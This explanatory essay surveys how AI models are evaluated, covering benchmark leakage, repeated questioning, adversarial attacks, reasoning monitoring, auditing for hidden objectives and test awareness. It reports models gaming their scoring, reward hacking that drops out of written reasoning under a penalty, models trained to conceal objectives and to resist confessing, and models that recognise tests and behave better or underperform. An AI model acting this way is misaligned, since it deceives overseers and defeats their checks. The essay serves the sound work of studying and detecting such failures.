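A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Its scores are too high if the questions have leaked into the training data. For example, a model that has memorised a fifth of the questions and can solve 60% of the rest will score 68%. A model can also score well by using a cue unrelated to the task. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes models that achieved top scores in diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often by picking up hospital-specific features such as the presence of medical devices. A model that can edit files may tamper with the program that marks its work. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks.

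Asking a question several times, in several wordings, helps to separate ability from luck. But a model can give consistent answers that make no sense. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those of models that simulate them. One model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time and contradicted itself on opposing personality items about 21% of the time, both more often than people did.

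In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. Such an input is strong evidence of a weakness, because anyone can check it. If the search finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the answer, but it may leave out what mattered. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of the episodes in which models gamed a task included an explicit written rationale. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found no such rationale in the other 28%, and might have missed some of the 72% too, because the models often seemed to treat the trick as legitimate problem-solving.

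Researchers can also inspect a system's internals, for instance with the probes that Gorbett and colleagues used to predict whether a claim is true. A probe may detect something that only correlates with its intended target. If the dishonest answers in its training data are longer than the honest ones, a probe for dishonesty may detect length instead. Testing it on long honest answers would reveal this. Another test is to alter the activity that the probe reads and see whether the system behaves differently.

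Finally, developers can monitor a system in use, which covers situations no tester imagined and failures too rare to appear in a test. A benchmark of 10,000 questions will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million queries. ChatGPT handles over 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Biecek and colleagues, so it would produce about 2,500 examples of such a failure daily. However, monitoring catches only failures that somebody recognises. About 1% of transcripts from the transcription model Whisper contain invented phrases or sentences, and a reader without the recording may have no way to tell which ones they are.

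| Evidence | What it observes | Characteristic artefact | What would probably expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Answers to fixed questions | Leaked questions, irrelevant cues or tampering inflate the score | New questions, data from another source, a look at the full record of each run |
| Repeated and reworded questions | Whether the answers are stable | Consistent errors look like knowledge | An answer key, or pairs of claims that can't both be true |
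| Adversarial testing | Failures that a search can find | A weak attack looks like a strong defence | An attack that searches in a different way |
| Written reasoning | What the model writes before answering | The text omits what mattered | Inspection of the finished work |
| Internals | Activity inside the system | A probe follows a correlate | Altering the activity and watching the behaviour |
| Monitoring in use | Real cases | Unrecognised failures look like successes | Checking a random sample against independent records |

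### Right once or right every time

A model can score high on a benchmark and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The paper used six answers to each version to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 out of 16.

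| Model | One try | Four tries at one version, all right | Four tries at all four versions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some of this drop is expected because getting 16 answers right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right each time, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did much better than that because it gets nearly every version either always right or always wrong.

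A tester therefore learns little more about this model by repeating a question, but often learns more by trying another version of it. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four versions. A tester who picked one version at random would have missed that failure three times out of four, however often they repeated it.

The stricter measure hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on 16 tries. Refusals, which count as failures, account for 4.4 points of the larger gap. The difference matters little to someone who reads every answer, but a lot to a company that wants a model to process thousands of forms unattended.

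Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so these failure rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. They also didn't give people the stricter test. People got 91% of the original versions right on their single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores, so it is unclear how many people would get 16 out of 16.

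As with AI judges, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In one family of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, giving wrong answers in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three versions produced 11 failures in total.

Longer reasoning helps with some kinds of error. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families on which it was fully consistent rose from 55% to 98%. For vision families, it rose only from 67% to 70%, perhaps because longer reasoning can correct a faulty calculation but still starts from the same misreading of the picture. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

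### Combining attacks on image classifiers

Repeated questions can make a system look worse than its benchmark score suggests, but adversarial testing has often made systems look better than they are. In the 2010s, researchers discovered that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a classifier mistake one object for another. They proposed many defences, and usually measured each one by the share of images the classifier still got right under attack.

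Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Some defences made the gradient useless without eliminating the pixel changes that fool the classifier. Gradient attacks then failed to find those changes, so the defences looked strong.

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a standard suite, AutoAttack. One attack searches at random and doesn't need a gradient, so it can succeed when the other three fail. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published defences. All but one did worse than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

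One successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust on that image, even if every other attack fails, so the results of attacks should not be averaged or put to a vote. Suppose that one attack breaks 30 images out of 100 and another breaks 25, including 15 that the first also broke. Together they break 40, so the classifier is robust on at most 60 images. Averaging the separate figures of 70 and 75 would give 72.5.

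The public leaderboard RobustBench later adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, which made defences easier to compare. But developers can tune a defence to any fixed set of attacks, and may end up with one that stops AutoAttack's four and little else. Evaluators therefore still need to design attacks for each defence.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Written reasoning is a useful check on a model only if training doesn't reward the model for hiding things in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, where this went wrong because a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

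*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its finished solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

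| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. So most of the 61% drop must have come from the model using fewer of these terms when it did mention a hack.

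In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the terms appeared about equally often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional hacking, because a model may also discover more hacks as ordinary training continues.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Once training has shaped the reasoning through such penalties, it is no longer an independent check on the model.

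### Searching for a hidden objective

Methods are easier to compare when somebody already knows what is wrong with the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the way its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

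The exercise produced two techniques that later auditors adopted: making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and giving it plain text to continue without the usual chat format. A model that has learned to conceal something when answering as an assistant may still reveal it in these settings.

Four teams are too few to compare techniques properly, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of an open model. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave them 56 models to investigate.

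The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models outperform. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain text to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
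| Chat and choosing the first words of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three techniques did better than ordinary chat because the helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the techniques did no better.

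Tools that inspect or alter a model's internals did worse overall than the best questioning techniques, but they sometimes gave the agent a useful lead. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found it through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists concepts active inside the model raised this to 8 runs by leading the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the questioning techniques raised it to 15.

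Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped find this behaviour, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

Adding a tool can also make an investigator neglect one that works. With summaries of automated test conversations, the agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 runs out of 64, up from 17. But it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and questioned the model only about a third as often. Across these two behaviours, total successes rose only from 77 to 78. Running separate investigations and pooling the findings might work better, although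 this would take more resources and produce more wrong guesses to rule out.

The agent succeeded in only 22% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models. Accidental faults may be even harder to find, because deliberately planting a behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model.

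*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted race, gender and age biases in models for a clinical setting and asked an auditing agent to find them. The agent's success at questioning correlated (0.79) with how often a model put its bias into words, which helps explain why questioning works on some models and fails on others. Questioning a model and reading its reasoning may share a weakness, since both can miss a bias that affects decisions without appearing in the text. An auditor could instead change only the patient's recorded race and compare the model's decisions.

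### When a system recognises a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected when the cars were being tested and reduced emissions only then. Researchers who measured the exhaust on the road found much higher emissions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

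Behavioural tests such as benchmarks, reworded questions and adversarial tests all depend on the system behaving as it would in ordinary use. If the system recognises them as tests, they can all be wrong in the same direction, however different they look.

Suppose that half of all systems have a serious fault, and that each test detects the fault 60% of the time. Sound systems always pass. If the tests are independent, passing five lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to about 1%. Now suppose that 30% of the faulty systems recognise every test and behave well. Passing five tests then lowers the probability only to about 23.5%, and passing more tests can't bring it below 23%.

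Developers now assess test awareness in its own right. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. MIRI cites a March 2026 note from Anthropic on test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. A model that recognises a test may seem safer than it is, because it may look better behaved in a test of its conduct or less capable in a test of dangerous abilities.

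Evaluators can look for mentions of testing in a model's reasoning, but the Gemini case shows why a fall in such mentions might not be an improvement. A better check is to run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can also try to suppress whatever internal activity represents being tested. Monitoring the system in use is the closest equivalent to measuring exhaust on the road, but it comes after the system has reached users.

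### The Model Science proposal

In June 2026, Biecek and colleagues proposed bringing these kinds of evidence together in a discipline they call Model Science. They think researchers spend too much effort on building the next model and too little on understanding the ones people already use. They propose four perspectives, which the chest X-ray models can illustrate:

| Perspective | Question | Possible study of the X-ray models |
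|---|---|---|
| Verify | Does the model work where people will use it? | Test it on images from other hospitals |
| Explore | What mechanisms produce its behaviour? | Find out which parts of the image affect the diagnosis |
| Steer | How can people change its behaviour without retraining? | Suppress its response to medical devices |
| Refine | How does training affect its behaviour? | Retrain it on images that break the link between devices and disease |

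Biecek and colleagues compare these perspectives to the parts of medicine. A doctor can diagnose a disease without being able to cure it, and understanding how a disease works doesn't automatically produce a treatment. They also recommend detailed studies of single models, much as neuroscientists learned what the hippocampus does by studying one patient, H.M., for decades. A public repository would record each finding about a particular version of a model, so that users of related models could look it up.

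The four perspectives address different questions, so their main benefit is coverage. They provide triangulation only when they test the same claim, such as that a model relies on medical devices visible in an image to diagnose COVID-19. If the model does badly at other hospitals and also changes its diagnosis when someone digitally removes a device from the image, the two results support each other. A repository organised by individual findings would make such overlaps easier to notice.

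Biecek and colleagues discuss the objection that enough testing could make models safe without anyone understanding how they work. They reply that testers can cover only the conditions they anticipate, and that tests alone can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Their example of aspirin partly supports the objection, since doctors used it for over seven decades before anyone discovered how it works. But a language model might act differently during a test, which aspirin can't do, so the comparison is less reassuring for language models. However, the AuditBench tools for examining a model's internals often failed, so understanding a model's mechanisms is not yet a dependable substitute for testing it.

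A more practical objection is the amount of work involved. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs of each combination, which required 11,648 investigations. The available models also change quickly. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose their questions, but Google had withdrawn it by the time they ran the main evaluation. Biecek and colleagues argue that knowledge of mechanisms stays useful longer than benchmark scores, because a mechanism found in GPT-2 still helps to explain later models. That is a good reason to study some models closely, though probably not every model a company releases.

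The results also can't sensibly be put on one scale, because a weighted total would let high accuracy make up for a hidden objective. Setting a minimum standard for each kind of evidence avoids this, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests, as with the 18 tests in the simulated job-programme trials.

A long list of weak tests can also give false assurance. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 22% of the time, as on the hardest models in AuditBench. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour falls only from 10% to 8%. If five such audits all found nothing, the probability would fall to 3% if their errors were independent, but would stay at 8% if they all missed the same models. A developer who reports a clean audit should therefore also report how often the same audit finds deliberately planted faults.
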